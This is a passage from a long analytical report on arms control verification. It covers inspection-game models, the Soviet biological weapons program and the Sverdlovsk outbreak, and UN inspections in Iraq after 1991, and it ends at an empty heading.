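Coe and Vaynman test the theory by looking at what officials believed during negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but never agreed to limit their armies or air forces. The British Admiralty thought inspections were unnecessary for counting ships or measuring guns. It accepted that small excesses in tonnage might go unnoticed but expected large ones to be discovered. A French delegate said that a country could hardly lay a ship's keel without the world knowing.

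Aircraft and soldiers were different, because airlines could supply bombers and conscription could quickly fill an army. Limits on them required inspectors, which the French insisted on. The victors had imposed close supervision on Germany after 1918, and both Britain and France thought it had worked. But Britain refused such supervision for itself because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. American officials feared that Japan would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

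The theory explains well why governments signed a naval treaty and no other, but it explains less about whether they kept it. National intelligence was good enough to persuade governments to sign, but it didn't stop several navies from exceeding their limits, as the previous section described.

During the Cold War, US officials described the trade-off almost exactly as it appears in the model. A 1951 CIA study concluded that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would also disclose more American secrets. The Soviet Union made a similar point from the other side in a 1959 proposal to the UN. It rejected most inspections on its territory until the late 1980s, but accepted them in Antarctica in 1959, where they didn't threaten its other military secrets.

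In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defenses, with inspectors to check. Moscow refused. The appendix cites records showing that American officials didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either. By the time of the SALT I talks, satellites could reliably count missile silos and submarines, though not missiles, so negotiators limited launchers and did without inspectors. The balance of forces had also changed, since a freeze in 1964 would have locked in a Soviet disadvantage in numbers.

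The INF Treaty of 1987 required inspectors because its missiles traveled on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States first asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", but settled for narrower ones after its own officials realized they couldn't accept the same in return. One Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a permitted one that looked similar, so American inspectors there used a sensor that could tell which type was leaving without revealing the permitted missile's design. American negotiators knew that Moscow could still hide some violations. Coe and Vaynman treat the treaty as proof that clever procedures can ease the trade-off, but the political change under Gorbachev may also have helped.

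The arms races in these cases and Iraq's account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how much was at stake, not how often the theory is right. The negotiating record can also mislead, because Washington sometimes proposed inspections it wouldn't have accepted itself, expecting Moscow to refuse and take the blame.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate, better sensors and more open societies would all ease the trade-off. A neutral inspectorate would report only whether a state complied, but both sides would have to trust it not to leak what it learned or cover up violations. They also note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made secret mechanized armies easy to spot but at an enormous cost to the economy. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*,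 examine the more general dilemma of states that want to limit military technology without giving up its civilian uses.

### Inspection games

Once a treaty provides for inspectors, they must decide when and where to look. Mathematicians have studied this as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break the rules. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned early studies of these games in the 1960s. Unlike Coe and Vaynman's model, many of these games predict that some cheating will happen.

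*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) begins with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If inspectors checked everyone, everyone would pay and the checks would waste money, but if they checked no one, nobody would pay. In the stable outcome, both sides act at random. Inspectors check just often enough to make dodging no cheaper on average than paying, so the share of passengers they check equals the fare divided by the fine. With an invented fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60 euros, they check 5 percent. The share of passengers who dodge equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so it doesn't depend on the fare. If a check costs 1.20 euros, 2 percent dodge.

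Avenhaus then models arms control inspections, assuming they never raise a false alarm. A state complies if the chance that a violation escapes notice is below 1/(1 + d/b), where d is the gain from an undetected violation and b is the loss from a detected one. If the gain is four times the loss, the chance of detection must exceed 80 percent for the state to comply.

False alarms change the result. An inspector who is sure that a state is complying would rather not inspect, because the only thing a visit could produce is a false alarm. The state can work this out, so full compliance is no longer stable. In the version where inspections are good enough to make cheating risky, the state cheats with probability

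1 / [1 + (benefit of a catch ÷ cost of a false alarm) × (chance of detection ÷ chance of a false alarm)]

For example, suppose the inspector has an 80 percent chance of detecting cheating and a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, and gains as much from catching the state as it loses from a false alarm. The state then cheats about 6 percent of the time. If the gain is ten times as large, the state cheats about 0.6 percent of the time.

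Avenhaus's remedy is for the inspector to commit in advance to always inspecting, and to announce how sensitive its tests will be. More sensitive tests catch more violations but also raise more false alarms. At the right sensitivity, the state gains nothing by cheating and so complies, though the inspector must still spend effort inspecting a state that is probably innocent. This is one argument for writing routine inspections into a treaty instead of inspecting only when a violation is suspected.

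von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspector who has only a few visits to spread over a longer time, while the violator counts them. The violator may steal nuclear material in stages, and the last theft can be the most valuable because it completes a bomb. In the simplest version, a state plans one violation within twelve months, and the penalty for getting caught equals the reward for success. By von Stengel's formula, one inspection leaves the violator with an expected gain of about 85 percent of the reward. Three inspections reduce this to 55 percent and six to 18 percent.

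The inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on earlier undetected violations, so the inspector can follow it without knowing about them. If the inspector can commit to its random schedule, the state complies as long as any inspections remain. After the last one it can violate freely, so an inspectorate shouldn't let a state learn that the year's final inspection has taken place.

These games assume that an inspector who visits at the right time will find the violation, or has a known chance of finding it. No random schedule of visits to declared plants would have found the uranium that Iraq kept at undeclared sites before 1991.

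### War on uncertain evidence

A rival's uncertainty is dangerous even to a state that complies. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model a state that can invest in a weapon that would shift the balance of power. If its rival sees the investment perfectly, peace lasts, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from arming. If the rival can't see it, the state may try to finish the weapon before the rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

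The political scientist William Spaniel explained the logic in a post on the blog Duck of Minerva. The rival would attack if it knew the state was arming, and the state would arm if it knew no attack was coming. Each therefore acts at random, as in the ticket game. Sometimes the rival attacks a state that isn't arming, which Debs and Monteiro call a "mistaken" war. They count the 2003 Iraq war as one, while Spaniel argued that Washington ignored clear signs of Iraqi cooperation just before the invasion.

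Spaniel also proposed that inspectors serve a different purpose by making cheating more expensive. A rival can persuade a state not to arm by offering concessions worth roughly what the state would win by arming, minus the cost of the program. If arming is cheap, those concessions are so large that the rival would rather fight. Inspectors close off the cheapest places to build, so a cheat has to use worse and more expensive ones. The rival can then offer less and may prefer that to fighting, so the arming state can benefit from having its own program made more costly. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspections raise k as well as τ. Debs and Monteiro accepted that this effect deserved study but held that inspections matter mainly for the information they give.

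Coe and Vaynman add a reason why states remain poorly informed about whether their rivals are arming. A state that isn't arming would prove it if it could trust its rival not to exploit what the inspectors learned. In their account, a mistaken war requires both uncertainty about arming and fear that the rival would exploit inspections.

Such models may also predict too many wars. The paper *Peaceful Uncertainty* concludes that earlier models of shifting power do so because they ignore how states keep revising uncertain estimates of each other's strength. Its statistical tests on past power shifts and wars between states support this, but they don't measure how often treaty members cheat.

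### Motives and measurements

Some critics deny that better monitoring could ever be enough. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, written for a US policy institute, David Trachtenberg (2025) argues that Russia and China want to overturn the existing order, which leaves no room for meaningful agreements. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a rival's intentions don't matter if monitoring is good enough, because any cheating meets an immediate response. But the model assumes that the injured state will respond, which Iklé doubted. Trachtenberg's objection also has force if a government thinks it would win an arms race at little cost, because it would then see little to gain from avoiding the race.

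The model treats regime survival mainly as a reason to refuse inspectors, but it can also be a reason to want the weapon. A ruler who thinks that only a bomb will protect him from invasion or a coup can't easily accept land, trade or money instead, because he might not live to enjoy them. The model measures everything on a single scale and assumes that some offer would be generous enough to replace the weapon.

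The model also treats each state as a single actor. Coe and Vaynman argue that American hawks and doves disagreed because they had different estimates of how likely Soviet cheating was and how much it would matter. Without the trade-off, they say, both countries could have accepted whatever monitoring satisfied the most suspicious faction. But their own account of the INF talks includes a faction with a different motive. Soviet political leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence. An army or weapons bureau with such interests could also continue a banned program that brings little benefit to the country as a whole.

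A government may also cheat because it believes that its rival is cheating. The appendix includes a version of the model in which both states can arm and watch each other. The surplus must then outweigh both states' temptations to arm at once, and the deal fails if inspections are too dangerous for either state. In that version too, neither state ever wrongly concludes that the other is arming. A government that did would think it had already lost the benefits of the deal, which in the invented example amounts to setting S at zero. It would then gain by cheating at any detection probability.

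The model's omission of false alarms matters for the same reason. Coe and Vaynman say in a note that a modest number wouldn't change their results, but that a higher number would make deals harder to sustain because a state could be punished despite complying. A government that expects to be accused whatever it does has less reason to comply.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between technologies that help states build nuclear weapons and technologies that help others detect the attempt. They combine the two in a Relative Advantage Index and warn that AI may speed up the first kind by substituting for scarce expertise. If it does, they argue, detection may not be enough, and governments will also have to control the enabling technologies. In terms of the earlier table, λ would rise while τ stayed the same, which can break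 a deal that used to hold.

*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), from a research sprint held that April, uses data on past agreements to examine whether states design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. Coe and Vaynman's theory doesn't give a simple prediction, because more dangerous weapons call for closer monitoring but also tend to be among a state's best-kept secrets, which makes close monitoring harder to accept.

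Researchers cannot directly test the cheating condition with statistics, because nobody can observe the cost of arming, its chance of success or the value of the result. Coe and Vaynman rely instead on what officials wrote about these quantities. In the invented example, increasing the chance of success from 10 to 20 percent per period raises the required detection probability from 27 to 68 percent. An intelligence agency would struggle to tell those two chances apart in a foreign weapons program, and the government running the program may not know which is right either.

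## The Soviet biological weapons program: evidence from defectors and archives

In Coe and Vaynman's model, no government signs an arms treaty that its rival could break with little risk of discovery. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) doesn't fit that prediction. The United States signed it in 1972 even though the treaty provided for no inspectors and US intelligence about Soviet laboratories was poor. The Soviet Union violated it from 1975, when it took effect, until at least 1992.

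### How the treaty lost its inspectors

Washington had little reason to hold out for stricter terms, because it had already announced the end of its own offensive biological weapons program on 25 November 1969. It destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them separately from chemical weapons. According to Leitenberg's testimony to a US congressional committee, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Moscow opposed the idea at first, changed its position in 1971 and then settled the final wording with Washington. The two governments deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

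Because the treaty didn't ban research, scientists could lawfully study dangerous microbes, and a laboratory full of them didn't prove a violation. Whether a state had broken the treaty depended on which microbes it kept, in what quantities, and why, and other members had no inspectors to check. But stricter terms might have kept the Soviet Union out, because it had long resisted inspections.

The Soviet program dated from 1928. According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016), who co-wrote a history of the program with Leitenberg, places the decision between 1969 and 1971. By either account, Soviet leaders had already decided to expand the program when they signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April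 1972.

### A weapons program with a civilian front

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that the government created in the early 1970s. The ministries of defense, agriculture and health ran the rest. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in all, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the facilities were plants kept ready to start production if a major war with the United States seemed near. Even a visitor would find it hard to tell such an idle plant from a civilian one.

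Few people knew the whole plan, so most Soviet officials had no chance to object to it. According to Leitenberg, the people who knew it were a small group of senior scientists, one directorate of the General Staff and senior officials of the commission that oversaw military industry. Zilinskas found that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn about high-level decisions.

Estimates of the program's staff differ. A Bangor Daily News article about Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history put the number at tens of thousands at the program's peak. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, gave figures of about 30,000 for Biopreparat and about 60,000 for the whole program, including the three ministries' laboratories and plants. Any total also depends on whether it includes staff at idle plants and people at dual-use sites who did ordinary medical or farm work. Russia hasn't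 released the records that could settle the question.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of the Ural Mountains. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock. People usually catch it through the skin, and more rarely by eating infected meat or breathing in spores. Sverdlovsk had a military microbiology laboratory, Compound 19. The military didn't even tell local health authorities what had happened, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, and the news reached the West that autumn.

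Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented this account in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths, and traced them to sick animals south of the city. The account was believable because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues heard the presentations and thought the account was plausible but needed more evidence. American intelligence agencies thought the victims had breathed in spores from the laboratory.

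Meselson's team finally got into Sverdlovsk in 1992 and published its results in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. The Russian government had compiled a list of 68 dead from KGB files to compensate their families. The researchers compared this list with gravestones and with pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed survivors and the relatives and friends of 43 victims. They dropped three names because preserved tissue didn't support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man.

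They then mapped where the patients had spent their days during the first week of April. Tainted meat should make people sick wherever they bought or ate it, while a cloud of spores should infect people downwind of its source. Of the 66 patients they could place, living and dead, 60 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometers long that ran south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Farther along the same line, livestock had died in six villages, the most distant about 50 kilometers away.

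Five patients also made it possible to date the release. They lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes for military reservists next to Compound 19, starting on Monday, 2 April. The wind blew along the strip from early morning until evening that day, and seldom did so again that month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later. The chairman of a Russian government committee objected that a leak should have caused far more cases beside the laboratory than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it drifts, so it reaches more people at a lower dose. Their calculated plume matched the shape of the strip.

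The study showed that the spores escaped from the military site and that the same cloud reached both people and animals, which disproved the official account that the animals had infected the people. But it didn't establish what the laboratory had been doing or what caused the leak. Officials there said that they had been developing a better vaccine, and the treaty allows protective work. Proof of the leak and the cover-up therefore didn't prove that there was a banned weapons program.

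American accusations in the 1980s were also less credible because a correct charge was paired with a weak one. In *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency accused Moscow of keeping an offensive program and of supplying toxins to its allies in Southeast Asia. The first charge was right, but the second rested partly on battlefield samples of "yellow rain", which Meselson and others showed to be bee droppings full of pollen. Anyone who rejected the first charge because the evidence for the second was weak would have been wrong.

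### Defectors and private protests

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the program's main research institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. British intelligence flew him to England, and British and American officials questioned him about his work. The public didn't learn his name until 1994.

In the spring of 1990 the two governments jointly and privately demanded that the Soviet Union end the program. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen further occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher or their senior officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, on the matter. They probably kept it private because publicity would have embarrassed Gorbachev, whom they needed for talks on German reunification and arms reductions.

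Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed, although Soviet records prove that he knew about it. Politburo members began discussing it in November 1986 under the label "Special Problems". They considered destroying the weapons stockpile and keeping everything else, but the destruction apparently didn't begin until late 1989. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) collects translated Soviet papers that the journalist David Hoffman first used in his book *The Dead Hand*. The papers record a debate among the top leaders over the cover-up and a decision to continue it after Pasechnik defected.

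Leitenberg says that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. Gorbachev was also losing control of the country, and in 1990 and 1991 he relied on the hard-liners who would have fought any exposure of the military. His denials were deliberate, but it's less clear that he could have closed the program if he had tried.

American and British teams visited some Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and a Soviet team that included Alibek toured American sites that December. Alibek, who had held a more senior position than Pasechnik, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the program.

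### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral process

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the 1979 anthrax outbreak there. In April 1992, as leader of independent Russia, he publicly admitted under US pressure that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program. In May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. He promised Bush and the British prime minister that he would abolish the program and dismiss the officers who had run it. According to Leitenberg, he did neither, and those officers had advised him in January 1992 to continue the program.

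More defectors came forward, and in September 1992 the United States and Britain concluded that the work was still going on. That month they got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, which committed it to opening the biological facilities of its Ministry of Defense. Visits to civilian sites in the three countries followed, but talks on visits to military sites dragged on from 1993 to 1996 without a result, and Russia never opened its three main military laboratories. Russia wanted matching access to American and British sites. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for stalling, and Yeltsin for losing interest despite appeals from President Bill Clinton.

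### Did Moscow think Washington was cheating?

Soviet leaders had some cause to suspect a secret American program, because American agencies had tried to convince them that one existed. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After the United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, the two agencies used a double agent to claim that a secret program continued. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971. The messages stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the decision that Leitenberg dates to the end of 1971.

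Scholars disagree about how much the deception mattered. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former US diplomat, connected the false reports to a Soviet decision in January 1973 to step up the work. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception a horrendous mistake that may have led to the expansion of the anthrax program in particular. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress, citing his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, that it hadn't affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements can be true, if the leaders would have cheated anyway but the reports influenced how much they spent on anthrax.

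The Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the American messages, but they were written fifteen years or more after the decision, so the omission proves little about what Brezhnev's government believed. Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed American program, though a suspicious government could have attributed that to good concealment. The age of the Soviet program is better evidence. It began in 1928, when no other country had one, so fear of an American program can't explain its origin.

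Zilinskas points to other pressures, neither of which required a belief in American cheating. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and leading scientists "played the military card", using the promise of new weapons to win money for genetic engineering. The military's way of choosing and buying weapons also favored the expansion. Leitenberg adds that the Soviet military could not reach the continental United States with these weapons, apart from Alaska, so Europe and China were the likelier targets. This makes it less convincing that the program was simply a response to an American threat, though American forces in Europe would have been within range.

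Inspections could have tested Moscow's suspicions as well as Washington's. The United States had ended its program, but the treaty gave it no agreed way to prove this. Alibek wrote that his tour of American sites in 1991, almost twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty, persuaded him that no American weapons program existed.

### Testimony against documents

Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet program comes from people who worked for Biopreparat. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of other people over roughly ten years, and learned far more from these interviews than from declassified records. They judged American intelligence on the program to be meager and often of dubious value in the 1970s, and only somewhat better in the 1980s.

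Scientists who fled or spoke out could describe their own institutes in detail, and several witnesses independently described the same organization. They were much weaker sources on why the leaders had ordered the work. Zilinskas notes that Biopreparat staff learned some of what they knew about military plans from army scientists, at work or while relaxing. None of the officers who ran the program has spoken or written about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

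Some claims have failed under scrutiny. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that Soviet engineers never completed or tested a system for carrying biological weapons on long-range missiles, contrary to a widely repeated claim that the missiles had been fitted for this, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of their book. Defectors sometimes have reasons to exaggerate, since their importance to a new government depends on what they can tell it. A claim can also become exaggerated as it passes from a colleague to a witness to a journalist.

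The Central Committee papers cover a shorter period, but unlike the scientists' accounts, they prove that leaders in the late 1980s knew of an illegal program, discussed it and chose to hide it. They therefore show that the country's leaders, and not only its army, deliberately violated the treaty. But the papers begin in 1986, and no comparable record of the original decision is public. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that Russia still kept the program's records secret. Russian law also makes it a crime to disclose information about the program.

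After Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials also went back to claiming that the Soviet program had been purely defensive. Yeltsin's admission therefore didn't bind the next government. It now has to be weighed against these denials, while the evidence from the anthrax map and the Politburo papers doesn't depend on what any Russian president says.

### What consultation and help achieved

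The managerial approach had few tools in this case. The convention had procedures for consultation and complaint, and from 1987 members could also exchange annual reports on their laboratories, known as confidence-building measures. But nobody checked the reports, so a state could easily file a false one.

Washington and London tried persuasion. They had a well-placed witness, presented their findings and repeatedly asked for an explanation. Contrary to what Chayes and Chayes would expect, Gorbachev didn't end the program, and he denied it until he lost power. This is only partial evidence against persuasion, because the pressure was private and the denials didn't damage the Soviet Union's reputation. After years of public dispute, the Soviet Union did admit a different violation, the Krasnoyarsk radar. The case also didn't test enforcement, because neither government threatened a serious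 penalty.

Help worked better once a government was willing to accept it. American and European programs paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian work. This gave foreign partners access to the facilities, where they could see that the work had turned to legitimate research and business. Leitenberg also found that virtually nothing from the Soviet program had spread to other countries. The defense ministry's laboratories took no part in the conversion programs, which had no effect on them. Economic need may explain part of the difference, because the civilian institutes had lost their state funding and needed foreign partners far more than the army did.

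### Russia's record and the verification talks in 2026

In its annual compliance report, the US State Department (2025) assessed that Russia maintains an offensive program in violation of the treaty, and that the Soviet program "was absorbed, not dismantled". Its public evidence includes renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on viruses for weapons, the closed military sites, and Russian declarations that it calls incomplete and misleading. This evidence is consistent with a banned program, but a secretive state might also renovate a laboratory for lawful defensive work. The department keeps some of its evidence classified. Leitenberg said in 2014 that outsiders had no way of knowing whether the closed laboratories were still making weapons, and nothing published since has revealed what happens inside them.

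The United States has relied on sanctions in its response. In April 2021 it explicitly accused Russia of having a current program for the first time. According to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, it raised no formal concern within the convention that year. In 2024 it sanctioned more Russian institutions, companies and individuals but held no talks with Russia about the violation.

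Russia has also used the convention's complaint procedure against its accusers. In 2022 it alleged that the United States was running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Ukraine denied this, and UN officials said that March that they had no information about any violation. The Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an inquiry in November, according to *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, a Kommersant article on Russia's continuing complaints. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* (2026), published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Russian policy institute, argues that without verification the treaty is turning into an arena for political accusations, which is true whoever makes them.

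Treaty members have been discussing a remedy since 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. This put verification back on the agenda for the first time since talks on a binding protocol collapsed in 2001. Richard Guthrie, who follows the talks for the newsletter CBW Events, described the August 2026 session in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegates had by then agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of a draft report. But they can reopen any paragraph until they adopt the whole text, which requires consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and at this one the United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the passage on verification. India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all members.

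Even if the talks succeed, inspections won't start soon. The draft would create another working group to discuss compliance and verification, and the delegates haven't settled whether what it produces could be legally binding. In August they agreed on nearly all the topics the new group would cover. The current group meets for the last time from 7 to 11 December 2026, just before the annual meeting of members, and reports to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned his colleagues that if they failed in December "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubted that many governments would then commit another four years to it.

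## Iraq after 1991: evidence from captured records and a post-war search

UN inspectors in Iraq had powers that no one has ever had under the BWC. After the 1991 Gulf War, Resolution 687 let the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the IAEA's new Action Team go to sites that Iraq hadn't declared and destroy or remove what they found. The resolution also called for continuing monitoring to stop Iraq from rebuilding what it had given up.

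Researchers also know more about the thinking of Iraq's leaders than about that of most other violators, because President Saddam Hussein recorded many meetings with his advisers and American-led forces captured the recordings when they overthrew him in 2003. In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly uses the recordings to trace what Iraq's leaders expected to gain by disarming.

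Iraq had good reason to comply. It had just lost a war, and a breach could void the cease-fire. It also faced a trade embargo, and before invading Kuwait it had imported 70 percent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals, according to Pauly. But the terms for lifting the embargo were less clear than the inspectors' powers. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto a decision to lift the ban on Iraqi exports. The Council's resolution required regular reviews of the restrictions on sales to Iraq in light of "the policies and practices of the Government of Iraq", which could include far more than weapons.

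### False declarations and secret destruction

In its first declaration, on 18 April 1991, Iraq listed some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles and said it had no biological weapons program, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. Four weeks later it added chemical weapons that it had left out. The Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation of the 2003 war, recorded that British intelligence officials were still "confident" that Iraq was under-reporting its missiles.

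Iraq's leaders at first meant to hide the entire nuclear program. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who oversaw much of the weapons work, told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration to write about nothing "except the activities that are known already". In late June, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots when inspectors tried to stop vehicles carrying calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. International teams later oversaw the destruction of the equipment. In September, Iraqis tried to stop inspectors from leaving a site with documents about the nuclear weapons work.

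These finds exposed an effort that Iraq had hidden for about a decade. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam put more resources into the nuclear program and made it secret. By 1987 a group of scientists was working on a bomb at Tuwaitha, a complex that also housed reactors under IAEA safeguards. After the invasion of Kuwait, Kamel ordered them to build one within six months, but the war stopped them. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the IAEA, compared the agency to "a beat cop with a blindfold". The agency's experience in Iraq shaped its dealings with North Korea, as the next section describes.

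Saddam at first wanted to restart the nuclear work after the war, according to Mahdi Obeidi, the scientist in charge of Iraq's uranium centrifuges. The threat of renewed force changed his mind, and in the summer of 1991 he had officials secretly destroy undeclared weapons and many of the records, with no inspectors present. A post-war CIA review, which Pauly quotes, concluded that Iraq's leaders had wanted to make their false declarations true before anyone could disprove them. They expected the inspections to end quickly. Instead, the review found, the secret destruction left Iraq "unable to provide convincing proof when it later tried to demonstrate compliance".

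Iraq was therefore obeying the ban on possessing the weapons while breaking its duty to declare them. But it did not give up everything that summer. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) that Iraq had hidden some missiles until late 1991 so that it could rebuild its force later. Between 1992 and 1994 Iraq also greatly expanded Al Hakam, a biological weapons plant disguised as a pesticide and animal feed factory. The common claim that Iraq disarmed in 1991 is roughly right about weapons but wrong about the biological program, which the Survey Group thinks Iraq abandoned only in late 1995.

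### The defection of Hussein Kamel

Iraq's leaders hoped that each concession would end the embargo. In November 1993, after refusing for two years, they accepted long-term monitoring but got no relief. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait, hoping to trade their withdrawal for an end to sanctions. The United States held the embargo together, and he backed down.

By mid-1995 UNSCOM had enough evidence to make it hard for Iraq to keep denying its biological program. In a recorded meeting that May, the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, recommended admitting that the program had existed. France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions, and he thought the gaps in Iraq's account made it impossible for them to argue Iraq's case. Kamel advised against revealing that Iraq had loaded biological agents into weapons. In July Iraq admitted the program but denied making weapons.

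On 7 August Kamel fled to Jordan. He told UN inspectors and American intelligence officers about biological warheads, the rushed attempt to build a bomb and a secret purchasing network in Europe. Within a week an Iraqi official had listed the programs Kamel knew about and noted which ones Iraq had already declared. Iraq then disclosed the rest. Officials also locked boxes of documents in a henhouse on Kamel's farm to make it look as if he had hidden them. On 18 August a security officer hinted that the inspectors should look there.

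The CIA judged after the 2003 war that Iraq's disclosures had been a genuine attempt to come clean, and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, the disclosures made Iraq look worse. They revealed a wider range of biological weapons than inspectors had suspected, and Western analysts concluded that Iraq was skilled at deception and confessed only when caught.

Inspectors forced Iraq to admit its biological program a month before Kamel defected, and Kamel then revealed the weapons. American officials, including Vice President Dick Cheney, nonetheless later cited his defection as proof that defectors reveal more than inspectors do. Coe and Vaynman similarly write that most of the biological program came to light only through Kamel's chance defection. Pauly points out that Iraq tended to confess to whatever it thought others already knew, so both the inspectors and Kamel contributed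 to its later admissions.

### How the inspections ended

After the defection, UNSCOM began investigating how Iraq had hidden its programs. It asked to visit more military facilities and Saddam's palaces, and Iraqi officials obstructed some of the visits. Saddam's government took the new inquiry as evidence that the United States was using the weapons issue as a pretext to overthrow him.

American officials gave him grounds for that belief. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright called for a "successor regime" and rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official US policy. Iraq had stopped cooperating with the inspectors that August. It agreed to resume in November, when the United States and Britain threatened to attack, but then went back on that agreement. The inspectors left on 16 December,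 just before four days of American and British air strikes, and Saddam kept them out for almost four years.

At a meeting shortly before the final break, Saddam told his colleagues that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw". He said he was worried they might think it still had hidden weapons. So even people close to him may not have been sure that Iraq had disarmed.

### The false alarm

With the inspectors gone, American analysts had little fresh information. The United States had no embassy in Iraq, and Saddam's security services made it dangerous to spy there. The CIA's *Iraq* (2002), an assessment dated 1 August, claimed that Iraq had maintained or expanded all its programs since 1998. The WMD Commission, another post-war investigation, reported that the agencies hadn't distorted the evidence and had believed what they told the president, but "were simply wrong".

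The agencies relied heavily on presumption. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on the commission's work, explain that analysts knew Iraq was good at hiding weapons, so they weren't surprised to find no direct evidence of them. But if analysts expect to find nothing whether or not the weapons exist, finding nothing can't change their minds. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that before 2002 the agencies had been broadly right about Iraq's nuclear and missile programs but had overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. The agencies may not have accounted for the decay of old stocks.

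Saddam allowed inspectors back in November 2002 after the Security Council passed Resolution 1441. The Council had by then replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix. That December Iraq submitted a new declaration, which the Survey Group says mostly repeated old information. Blix recalled that in the following weeks Iraq made an "almost frantic" effort to find evidence and produce people for interviews. The inspectors also found that Iraq's Al Samoud II missile violated the rules by flying farther than the permitted 150 kilometers. Iraq had begun to destroy these missiles under UN supervision when the inspectors withdrew in March 2003, ahead of the invasion.

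Better evidence might not have stopped the war, because President George W. Bush also wanted Saddam gone. He told an interviewer in April 2002, "I have made up my mind that Saddam needs to go". In March 2003 he said privately that American forces would go in even if Saddam left. An Iraqi official told Blix in February 2003 that "nothing you or we can do will stop it". According to Time, the war killed 4,486 American troops, 318 of their allies and untold thousands of Iraqis.

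### What the search found

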